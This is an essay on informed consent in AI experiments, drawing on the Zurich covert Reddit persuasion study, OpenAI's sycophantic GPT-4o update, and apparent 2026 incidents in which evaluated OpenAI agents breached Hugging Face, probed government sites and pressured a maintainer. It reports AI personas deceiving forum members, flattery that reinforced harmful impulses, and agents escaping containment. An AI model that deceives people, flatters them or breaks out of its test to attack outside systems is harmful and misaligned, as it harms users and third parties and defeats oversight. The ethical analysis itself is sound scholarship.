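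The researchers argued that the forum was an ethical setting for their experiment because its members ask strangers to change their minds. This is their best defence, and it covers part of what they did, since anyone who posts there has agreed to hear uncomfortable arguments. But the forum bans undisclosed AI, and a member who gives weight to a rape survivor's account hasn't agreed to be persuaded by an AI posing as one.

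### Who reviewed it, and what followed

The researchers applied to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* in Research Live, a market-research news site. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and fully follow the platform's rules. They did not follow those rules, and later said the committee had approved their approach. The university replied that the committee's advice isn't binding. Swiss federal law requires ethics approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for a study of persuasion. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, says the study went beyond the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed.

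Ho (2025), in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit's own defences hid the comments of 21 of them from other users within two weeks. The researchers continued with the other 13. They contacted the moderators on 17 March, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

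The university at first defended the project. According to Retraction Watch in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), it formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before such studies begin.

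Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. That is hard to accept compared with the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which men died. But some of the harm here was different because it fell on the forum as a whole. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could work if they didn't.

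The Zurich researchers argued for secrecy because people who know they are in a study behave differently, whereas a propagandist's targets won't know they are being targeted. They were right that this matters, but researchers can hide a good deal from people who have agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study that the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford both reviewed, every participant consented to a conversation without learning whether the other party was a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented after a warning that what they read might be inaccurate, and those the AI had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory went through a correction before leaving. These studies still can't show how someone reacts to an AI that turns up unannounced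 in a favourite forum, so asking for consent would have made the Zurich study somewhat less realistic.

The researchers could also have asked the moderators for permission. The moderators told the forum that they would have declined, which may be why nobody asked, but a likely refusal is a poor excuse for not asking. They regularly help researchers who approach them first, and they saw no comparable problem when OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the bioethicist Samia Hurst compared the moderators to a school's administrators, whose permission a researcher needs before studying the pupils. Such gatekeeper permission protects a group but isn't the consent of its members. Hurst would have required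 it, along with a chance for members to withdraw their data afterwards. She also admitted that a committee might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, the day before the moderators' announcement, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to an earlier OpenAI post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

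OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-4o before releasing it. The model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate flattering answers highly in the moment, and ratings of single answers can't show whether weeks of flattery are good for them.

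No ethics review board examined the comparison or the release, and American law didn't require a review, since OpenAI was trying to improve a product. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, praised the second for its detail. Willison (2025) compared it to the report an engineer writes after a service breaks down, and OpenAI also saw the episode as a service failure. A review board would have asked about the people who confided in the model over those few days, and whether anyone should tell them that its encouragement had been a fault.

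Unlike the people on r/ChangeMyView, ChatGPT's users knew they were talking to an AI. OpenAI also didn't intend the sycophancy, and it reversed the update within days. Its terms of service permitted the change, but it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A user who opened ChatGPT on 26 April to decide whether to leave a marriage therefore had no reason to think that its answers had become more sycophantic since the week before, even though this mattered to the decision.

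OpenAI proposed several remedies, including an additional testing phase that users could choose to join before a launch. This comes close to consent, and it is practical for this kind of test because a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find some who want to try an unproven version. It wouldn't protect everyone, because volunteers may be more confident or less lonely than the users most at risk from flattery. An update could therefore do well with volunteers and still cause harm on release.

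### A trial that asked first

Below OpenAI's explanation, the forum poster added links to a study that OpenAI had published with the MIT Media Lab a month earlier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) recruited 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. An ethics review board had approved the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

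The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. At first, people who used a voice version seemed to do better than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In every version, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. Since participants chose how much to use it, the trial can't show whether heavy use made them lonely or lonely people used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

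Despite its limits, the trial shows that researchers can study a popular chatbot's effects on mental health with people's agreement. The risks were close to those that users run anyway, and the participants knew they were in a study. The project also relied on a companion study, in which OpenAI used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional attachment. Most of the people who wrote them hadn't signed up for research. The companion study didn't change the chatbot, and no employee had to read the conversations, so it was far less intrusive than the Zurich profiling. But it used data from many more people than the thousand who took part in the trial.

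### People outside the test

Everyone in the cases so far was at least using the service on which the test took place. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran tests in which an AI agent pressured a real open-source maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into software that anyone may use and modify, and many are volunteers. The institute was testing the agent, and the maintainer was just someone the agent dealt with.

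Human researchers had already tested maintainers in a similar way. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would notice. They didn't tell the maintainers or get proper approval first. The university's review board later accepted that this wasn't research on human subjects, because the researchers were studying a process. The maintainers, who had spent their time reviewing the code, were furious, and for a while the project refused contributions from the whole university. A board could reason the same way about an AI agent's test, and the person under pressure would again not count as a research subject.

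The breach of Hugging Face shows how far a test can spread before the people running it understand what has happened. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. The people affected therefore learned of the attack before they or OpenAI knew it had come from a test. No consent procedure could have worked, because OpenAI didn't know Hugging Face was involved until a week after the attack. OpenAI and METR published fuller reports on 26 August.

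The public waited longer to hear about the incidents on American government websites. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed such sites over the summer, and that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing this. One of the systems involved was a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The test used patients' data only if the agents read the records behind the portal as well as probing it. Either way, patients could hardly have protected themselves, because they have to give Medicare their medical details to get their care paid for and can't move to a rival insurer whose website no AI agent has visited.

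A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a disease to test a vaccine, is a closer medical parallel to these incidents than an ordinary drug trial. Only the volunteers consent, and Sen and colleagues list separate safeguards for their neighbours, including monitoring to keep the infection from spreading beyond the participants. Researchers don't ask the whole town for consent, but they have a duty to keep the neighbours out of the experiment. If an infection escaped, the main complaint should be that the researchers failed to contain it, rather than that the neighbours hadn't consented. A developer that lets an agent escape from a test has failed in the same duty to people outside the test.

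### The European consent rule for real-world tests

The EU AI Act contains a consent rule for AI tests outside the laboratory. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. These systems are listed in the Act's third annex and include software for hiring workers, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on welfare benefits. The developer must get a national authority to approve its test plan, though in some countries approval is automatic if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so that a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects can still get an interview.

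Under Article 61 of the EU AI Act, people must receive clear information before they consent to take part in a test. This includes the test's aims, its expected length, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The developer must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. These terms are close to the Common Rule's, and they bind private companies.

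The main exception is for law enforcement. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test and its outcome don't harm the people involved and their data is deleted afterwards. Tests inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises a developer's work, follow terms agreed with that authority. The Act doesn't cover systems used solely for military or national security purposes.

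The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and, as *The National Law Review* reported, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter, on support for innovation, so they appear to have started on time. If so, a company that tests hiring software on applicants under Article 60 needs their consent now, but a company that simply sells the software doesn't have to meet the main high-risk requirements until December 2027, which gives a developer in a hurry little reason to choose the test.

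The gap will narrow when the postponed duties begin, but the consent rule will still apply only until a system goes on the market. After that, the Act generally requires organisations that use the system to inform people but not to ask for their consent. This order is arguably reasonable, since the system should have passed its checks by then, but it means the consent requirement ends just as the number of people exposed starts to grow.

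Article 61 would probably not have required consent in any of the cases above, even if they had happened in the EU this autumn. A general chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, and neither is software for arguing with strangers online, unless it is meant to influence votes. Agents that break out of a closed test aren't taking part in a planned trial with enrolled subjects.

### Where asking would have worked

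Consent rules fit the Zurich experiment well. The researchers chose particular people, did something to each of them, measured the response and planned to publish general findings. They could have left out anyone who refused. The rules fit the Facebook study almost as well, except that a gap in American law let the company avoid review. For GPT-4o, they suit the small comparison before launch much better than the release, since hundreds of millions of people asked to consent to every update would soon agree without reading, as they do with terms of service.

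A duty to seek consent would have done less to protect the maintainer, Hugging Face and the Medicare patients. They can fairly complain that nobody had their permission, and the lack of permission is much of what makes a break-in wrong. But the developers weren't trying to involve them, so the duty wouldn't have prompted anyone to contact them. Better containment or faster disclosure would have protected them.

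Researchers and companies have sometimes failed to ask for people's consent when asking was practical. Critics who think AI development is an experiment on all of humanity can fairly cite this as a reason not to rely on developers' and researchers' goodwill when asking is impractical. Of these cases, consent rules work best for the Zurich researchers' covert study of a web forum, because the researchers could have left out anyone who refused and continued with the rest. But that study has nothing to do with catastrophe. Consent would have helped least in the cases that do, because a developer whose systems might endanger everyone cannot leave out the people who refuse.

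## Why consent matters, on Kantian grounds

Suppose researchers secretly give ten people a dangerous drug. Two die, but the results save thousands of lives. Someone who judges actions only by adding up benefits and harms would have to approve, at least if the researchers had no other way to get the results. Research codes forbid such an experiment, and they normally require consent even for a study very unlikely to hurt anyone.

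The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven main arguments for this requirement, including protection, trust and freedom from domination. Protection is the simplest, but it hardly explains what was wrong with Facebook's experiment, which barely affected anyone. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant offers an explanation that covers both that experiment and the deadly study.

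### From Kant's formula to consent

In 1785 Kant wrote that everyone must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this the formula of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that people constantly use each other without doing anything wrong, as when a customer uses a waiter to get dinner. Kant objected only to using someone *merely* as a means, and he wrote little about what that involves.

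Most interpretations of Kant on consent start from his example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because he doesn't know what it is. In 1989, the philosopher Onora O'Neill applied the same reasoning to coercion. A mugger's victim knows what is happening, but the mugger will take the money even if the victim refuses.

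Deception and coercion deprive people of any real chance to say no. A researcher who wants to use people without wronging them must therefore tell them the truth about the study and let them refuse. These duties correspond to disclosure and voluntariness, two of the main parts of informed consent.

The argument doesn't depend on harm. If the borrower unexpectedly inherits a fortune and repays the loan, the lender has lost nothing, but the borrower still deceived him to get the money. Likewise, a member of r/ChangeMyView who argued with one of the Zurich researchers' fake accounts has a complaint against the researchers even if she enjoyed the exchange.

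Kant thought the ban on using people without their consent had no exceptions. Many philosophers now doubt this, and some would allow using one person without consent to save a million from a nuclear attack. If high enough stakes can override the ban, an AI company could argue that a cure for cancer does. But the cure would excuse using people without asking only if asking would have prevented it.

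A larger problem with basing the charge against AI on Kant's formula is that the formula only bans using people merely as means, and exposing people to danger isn't always using them. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will be hurt, doesn't use the bystanders, because he doesn't intentionally do anything to them. OpenAI does use the people whose conversations it studies. But a developer whose system might one day kill everyone doesn't use most of those people, so they are more like the bystanders. The pilot may still be acting wrongly, but the ban isn't enough to show that he is. Kant himself thought that people could wrong others without using them, for instance by showing contempt.

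Critics could narrow this gap if using information about a person counts as using the person, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open. Companies train AI models on text by a vast number of people, most of whom never agreed to it. Those people could then object to how the companies used their writing, but the complaint about catastrophe is a different one, because someone who has never written anything online is in just as much danger.

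### Actual, possible and hypothetical consent

Even when a researcher is clearly using someone, philosophers disagree about what kind of consent is needed. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia helps distinguish the possibilities. A patient arrives in an emergency room unconscious and badly injured. The doctor believes only an experimental treatment can save his life, so she enrols him in a study of a new way to prevent blood loss.

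Actual consent is consent that a person gives, and this patient has given none. Possible consent is consent that a person could give or refuse, and the patient can do neither while unconscious. Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if they were rational or informed, and he would presumably agree to the treatment, since he will probably die without it. Only hypothetical consent supports treating him, yet most people would think the doctor was right to go ahead.

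Hypothetical consent can also justify too much. The British philosopher Derek Parfit read Kant as forbidding only treatment to which a person could not rationally consent. Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), applies this reading to a heavy man on a footbridge who could rationally agree to die to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Someone who pushed him off without asking would not be using him merely as a means. Parfit took this as a reason to reject the principle. Kleingeld thinks he misread Kant, who never suggested that people may kill or steal whenever the victim could rationally agree.

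Kleingeld argues that Kant required people to make their use of others depend, as a matter of principle, on those others' actual consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments. One of them happens to agree, because he thinks the results will benefit humanity. His agreement doesn't improve the dictator's conduct, because she would have used him anyway. By this standard, an AI company can't defend a secret test by finding out afterwards that most users didn't mind.

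Kleingeld has trouble with the case of a doctor who treats an emergency patient and also collects data from him without his consent. Kleingeld can explain why it is fine to resuscitate an unconscious jogger, since the rescuer is helping the jogger, not using her. That explanation would also cover the doctor's treatment of her patient, but not her data collection.

Research codes generally require actual consent. Point 1 of the Nuremberg Code, reproduced in LSU Law's *The Nuremberg Code*, has no exception for emergencies. Later rules allow studies like this doctor's only as exceptions, under strict conditions.

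Both sides of the AI debate are tempted to appeal to hypothetical consent. A developer might argue that people would accept the risks if they understood what AI could do for medicine. Torres also relies on hypothetical consent when predicting how the public would vote. Even a correct prediction would not satisfy a rule that requires researchers to ask. The developer's prediction is especially suspect because the party that wants to go ahead is deciding what everyone else would say.

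### Consent as giving up a claim

O'Neill (2003) later argued, in *Some limits of informed consent*, that the purpose of consent procedures is to give people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Patients can check for deception by asking for more information, and for coercion by changing their minds.

Beauchamp and Childress base consent on respect for individual autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. O'Neill objects that writers use "autonomy" to mean too many things. She quotes a survey by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who found that they had equated it with liberty, dignity, self-knowledge, freedom from obligation and much else. She adds that consent rules protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent ones. In her view, most modern accounts of autonomy have also moved away from Kant, who connected it with acting on principles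 that everyone could adopt.

Beauchamp and Childress can reply that a choice is autonomous if a person makes it intentionally, with understanding and free of controlling influences, and that a timid patient can meet this modest standard. On this definition, their view and O'Neill's require nearly the same things of a researcher. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual view but finds her alternative inadequate.

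The two views differ more when a company exposes strangers to a risk openly, without lies or threats. On the individual autonomy view, the strangers can object that the company made a decision about their lives for them. On O'Neill's view, they would probably have to show that the company misled or coerced them, or make a complaint that isn't about consent.

O'Neill also argues that people who consent to something don't automatically consent to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and were appalled to learn that staff had removed whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right that they hadn't agreed to this. Similarly, someone who accepts ChatGPT's terms to get help with a letter hasn't agreed to the development of a far more dangerous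 successor, even if their subscription helps pay for it.

Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), describe consent as waiving other obligations, prohibitions and rights in controlled and specific ways. A patient who consents to an operation waives the usual prohibition on cutting them open, but only for one surgeon and one procedure. Consent does nothing if there was no prohibition to waive. A café owner doesn't need a rival's permission to open across the street, even if the competition ruins the rival, because the rival has no right to be free of competition.

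If this is right, not asking the public about AI doesn't in itself show that anyone has wronged them. The lack of consent wrongs people only if they already had a claim against the risk. Melissa Fahmy reaches a related conclusion about Kant in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), where she holds that we use someone merely as a means when the use violates a duty we owe that person. Critics therefore have to identify the claim or the duty first.

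Some of the cases involve clear claims. Hugging Face had a claim against anyone breaking into its systems, and the members of r/ChangeMyView had one against researchers lying to them about who they were. It is harder to tell whether people have a claim against being exposed to catastrophic risk. Everyone has a claim against being killed, but it doesn't follow that they have a claim against every action that might kill them. Drivers impose a small risk on pedestrians without asking, and if each pedestrian could veto that risk, nobody could drive.

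The risk from a driver is tiny, though, and pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The law also limits how fast people may drive and punishes those who are reckless. A company that ran even a 1% risk of killing everyone would be doing something very different, and it is hard to believe people would have no claim against it. But this argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, which is the most disputed part of the case, and a critic who says only that nobody consented has not addressed it.

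O'Neill gives another reason not to rely on individual consent here. She regards it as useless for choosing public health policies, because these have to be the same for everyone. A city can't supply each resident with water of a different purity. Britain lets parents refuse to vaccinate their children against measles, and some refused while relying on the protection from other people's vaccinated children. As more parents refused, that protection weakened.

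The risk of an AI catastrophe is like the quality of tap water in that nobody can choose a different level from their neighbours. But a public authority sets the standard for water, while AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk to impose. People can object to that without claiming that a company should have asked each of them for consent.

### How Kantian was the Nuremberg Code?

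The people who shaped the Nuremberg Code's demand for voluntary consent mostly drew on ideas other than Kant's, though it looks like an application of his ethics. In *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients*, the historian Paul Weindling (2015) traces its origins to the prisoners. In March 1945, prisoner doctors freed from Auschwitz issued an international declaration that the camp had treated prisoners as experimental animals, hoping the Allies would put those responsible on trial.

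Two of the medical experts at the trial, the physiologist Andrew Ivy and the neurologist Leo Alexander, drew on Hippocrates and the doctor's duty to care for patients. John Thompson, an Allied intelligence officer who investigated the experiments, combined the ideas of the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber and the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. Ivy's draft rules of 1946 required researchers to use only volunteers and tell them about any hazards. Weindling describes this as a bargain between researcher and subject, and connects consent more generally with the philosophical tradition of contracts. Ivy also wanted to preserve public confidence in legitimate research.

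Alexander wanted "enlightened consent," which required the subject to understand the exact nature and consequences of the experiment. According to Weindling, the judges preferred Ivy's less comprehensive idea of voluntary consent but added the subject's freedom to end the experiment. The phrase "informed consent" isn't in the Code, which people began calling the Nuremberg Code only in the 1960s.

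So Kant offers a justification for the Code, not an account of its history. That doesn't make the justification any worse, and it has the practical advantage of not depending on whether a study is called an experiment. In a later Nuremberg trial, managers of the chemical company IG Farben faced charges over drugs that doctors had tried on concentration-camp prisoners. The defence argued that the German word *Versuch* in the doctors' reports meant "test" and not "experiment". The judges gave the defendants the benefit of the doubt and found this part of the charge unproven. Kant's formula would have applied whichever word was used, and it also applies when an AI company describes a study of its users as a product test.

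### Hans Jonas on progress

In 1968 the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a lecture on medical experiments at a conference of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Academy published it the next year as "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects". In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher had described twenty-two American studies in which researchers had put people at risk, often without their knowledge. Many scientists feared that stricter rules would slow medical progress.

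Jonas thought that even Kant's language of means and ends didn't quite capture the problem with experimenting on people. Julia Palmieri explains in *Treating the Body as a Thing* that he accepted that people serve as means in all kinds of social relations. But he thought an experiment goes further and turns a person into a thing, a sample that researchers act on. Jonas didn't believe that permission alone could fix this. The subject also has to adopt the purpose of the research as their own and pursue it with the researcher.

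That led Jonas to an unusual rule for recruiting subjects. The people who best understand the research and most want it to succeed should volunteer first, starting with the researchers themselves. Next come other educated, highly motivated people who are free to refuse. Researchers should turn last to the sick and the dependent, even though these people are often the easiest to recruit. Jonas added that experiments on patients had to concern the patients' own disease. With a new chatbot, his rule would put the company's own staff first, outside volunteers next, and teenagers and people in distress last.

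Jonas knew that this would slow research, and he accepted the delay. "Progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment," he wrote, and he saw nothing sacred about its speed. He argued that our descendants have a right to inherit an unplundered planet but no right to new miracle cures. He thought slower progress against a disease would be terrible for the people who had it but would not threaten society, whereas losing the moral values that restrain research would.

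This argument counts against the claim that developers have to take risks now because AI could cure diseases. If cures are optional, the people who would benefit can't demand that everyone else accept a serious danger to get them sooner. A patient with two years to live could fairly reply that nobody else should get to call a cure optional. The patient's need is a reason to accept some risk, but not unlimited risk.

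Developers have a better answer to Jonas if they can show that building AI carefully prevents a disaster. They might argue that a less cautious rival would otherwise build the same system. Jonas distinguished between improving life and averting a catastrophe, and he allowed society to ask more of people in an emergency. But this answer depends on a forecast of what rivals would do, which is hard to check and convenient for any company that wants to keep building.

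### Do developers share the risk?

Jonas wanted researchers to be the first subjects of their own experiments. Point 5 of the Nuremberg Code bans deadly or disabling experiments "except perhaps" where the physicians running them also serve as subjects. This exception probably came from Alexander, whose draft allowed significant risks only if there was no other way to get the knowledge and the experimenter was willing to risk his own life. Ivy had tried a seawater experiment on himself.

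A famous example was the US Army's research on yellow fever in Cuba in 1900. Several of the doctors had agreed to experiment on themselves, and one of them, Jesse Lazear, died after a mosquito bit him. Walter Reed, who led the research, was in Washington at the time.

A defender of AI companies could argue that their staff are in the same position as Lazear, because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people at OpenAI and Anthropic and their children. This answers one accusation, that AI developers plan to sacrifice other people while staying safe themselves, as the Dachau experimenters did when they stayed warm while their prisoners froze. The danger to their own lives also gives developers a reason to be careful, and suggests that they sincerely believe the risk is worth taking.

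However, their sincerity doesn't entitle them to take the risk on anyone else's behalf. Point 5 makes a possible exception to the ban on deadly experiments when the physicians are also subjects, but it makes no exception to Point 1, so they still need the consent of every other subject. Lazear's willingness to face an infected mosquito would not have entitled him to release a swarm of them in Havana. A drunk driver also risks his own life, but that doesn't make up for the danger to other people on the road.

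People who face the same danger may also have different reasons to accept it. The founder of an AI company could become rich and famous if the technology succeeds. A farmer in Malawi might get better medical advice, or might lose a market to automated competitors, and has no say in how the founder weighs those possibilities. The founder may think a 5% risk is worth taking, and the farmer may understand the risk and still reasonably disagree.

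Developers often don't share the risk of less extreme harms. The engineers who released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o knew how such systems work, and they were probably less likely than a lonely user to mistake its praise for good judgment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it was Hugging Face's security that failed. OpenAI was embarrassed and had to pause some of its work, but it had chosen to run the evaluation.

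A company could make the comparison with Lazear more convincing by letting its own staff face the risks of a new system before anyone else does. It can do this with a chatbot that might make people dependent on it, but not with a system that might escape its developer's control and kill everyone, because the staff would face that risk at the same time as everyone else.

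## Whether consent to frontier AI could be informed

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that even if everyone endangered by AI agreed to let a company continue developing it, their consent wouldn't count, because nobody can understand what they would be agreeing to.

He made the argument in June 2024 while discussing cars. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that people need data to weigh a technology's benefits against the deaths it causes. With an unpredictable AI, they might gain 10 trillion dollars without knowing how many people would die. Building it would be an experiment on eight billion people without their consent, and they couldn't give informed consent even if they wanted to. In 2025 he repeated the argument on another podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*, and concluded that the experiment can never be ethical.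 Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An experiment on people is ethical only if they give informed consent.
2. People can give informed consent only if they understand what they are agreeing to.
3. Nobody can fully explain or predict what an advanced AI system will do.
4. So nobody can understand what they would be agreeing to if they agreed to the development of such a system.
5. So nobody can give informed consent to it.
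6. Developing advanced AI is an experiment on everyone.
7. So the experiment can never be ethical.

The first premise is too strict as stated, because research ethics allows some studies without consent, and the sixth depends on what counts as an experiment. But the argument relies mostly on the inference from "nobody can predict or explain the system" to "nobody can understand what they would be agreeing to".

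Yampolskiy is mainly talking about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any person. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he supports narrow tools, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold. His argument therefore applies to today's chatbots only as steps towards something more dangerous.

### What Yampolskiy's papers show

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offered a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

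At most, Yampolskiy's proof shows that nobody can predict every decision exactly. He points out that Deep Blue's developers didn't know which moves the chess computer would make, but could predict that it would play to win. He accepts that people can make statistical predictions, and can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps to it. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible, but people can still try to make AI safer.

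Someone can give informed consent to play Deep Blue for money without being able to predict its moves, as long as she knows that she will almost certainly lose and how much. She can predict that she will lose because Deep Blue's developers gave it a known goal. People might not know a superintelligence's goal, and then they couldn't predict the outcome either. But whether developers can discover or shape an AI system's goals is an open research question, which the proof doesn't address.

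In a companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argued that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and simple enough to understand. He imagines an AI system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. If it cites only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also affected the result. If it reports all hundred along with the weights of its neural network, the applicant learns nothing useful.

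Informed consent has never required a completely accurate explanation. Doctors don't fully understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, but patients can consent to them because doctors know what usually happens and how often something goes wrong. Yampolskiy adds that people are also "black boxes" who are bad at explaining how they recognise a face. If consent required a complete account of how decisions are made, nobody could consent to an operation by a human surgeon.

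People need to know the range of outcomes that could affect them. In his conversation with Fridman, Yampolskiy gave a better reason to doubt that they can know this. He argued that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule out abilities nobody thought to test for. He said that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could use. Fridman replied that AI improves step by step, so people should be able to foresee and prepare for the kinds of harm it might do, if not the exact harms.

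Yampolskiy answered that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. He said he would accept a training run if they could accurately list beforehand every ability the trained model would have. Developers can't do that today, but that doesn't show they never could. His condition is also stricter than what is asked of drug companies, which don't have to list every effect of a new drug before testing it on people.

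Yampolskiy's confidence about the outcome also fits badly with his argument about consent. In September 2026, the host of The Great Simplification asked about his estimate that the chance of AI causing human extinction is above 99%. Yampolskiy said the figure expresses his view that controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, rather than a measured probability. He also said the Hugging Face breach confirmed his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from confinement. If he is right that developers would lose control of a superintelligence, people can already know the most important fact about it. They could then make an informed decision to refuse it, and arguably an informed but reckless decision to accept it.

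### Agreeing to an unknown risk

Martin and Schinzinger proposed that developers widely publish the information a rational person would need in order to consent. Van de Poel replies that with an experimental technology, this information sometimes doesn't exist. He argues that medical researchers usually know what the possible effects are, even if they don't know how likely each one is, but that with a new technology, even the possible effects may be unknown. He concludes that informed consent is often the wrong test.

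Medical researchers don't always know a drug's possible effects, though. Before a first-in-human trial, they have tested the drug only in laboratories and on animals. In London in March 2006, six healthy men took an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within hours their immune systems were attacking their own organs. All six needed intensive care and survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

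Critics blamed the researchers for giving the drug to all six men within a short time instead of waiting to see how the first reacted. European regulators later advised researchers to start with one volunteer. They still allowed first-in-human trials, despite the possible objection that nobody can consent to an unforeseen danger.

The Common Rule allows people to consent to research even when some of its risks are unknown. Where appropriate, researchers must warn them that a procedure may involve risks that are "currently unforeseeable". They must also pass on significant new findings that might affect someone's willingness to continue. A volunteer in a drug trial can understand how little anyone knows about the drug's effects and decide whether to take part anyway.

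A trial volunteer's consent depends on the researchers telling her when they learn more. In January 2016, a volunteer in a trial in Rennes, France, went to hospital after taking a new drug for several days. The next morning, staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose. The hospitalised volunteer later died, and some of the others suffered neurological damage. Government inspectors criticised the company running the trial for failing to tell the other volunteers about his condition so that they could decide whether to continue.

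People can consent to an unknown risk if someone tells them that it is unknown. An AI company could meet this standard with volunteers who try a new chatbot. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI couldn't have warned users about a degree of flattery it hadn't recognised, but it could have told them that the update might affect them in ways it hadn't discovered.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker for superintelligence. A volunteer may know nothing about a particular drug, but she can find out how earlier trials went. In 2015 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues reviewed 394 early trials at Pfizer, in which 11,028 people had taken a drug under study and none had died. Superintelligence has no comparable record because nobody has built it. Yampolskiy also warned on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a series of harmless releases could make people too confident about the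 next one.

A drug volunteer also knows roughly how bad things could get, since the drug might kill her. People exposed to frontier AI can know that it might kill them and everyone else. Yampolskiy thinks it could do worse, and warns of "suffering risks", outcomes in which people would wish they were dead. A danger with no upper limit is hard to weigh, but knowing about it is still relevant to consent, since someone could sensibly refuse because of it.

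### Would this rule out every new technology?

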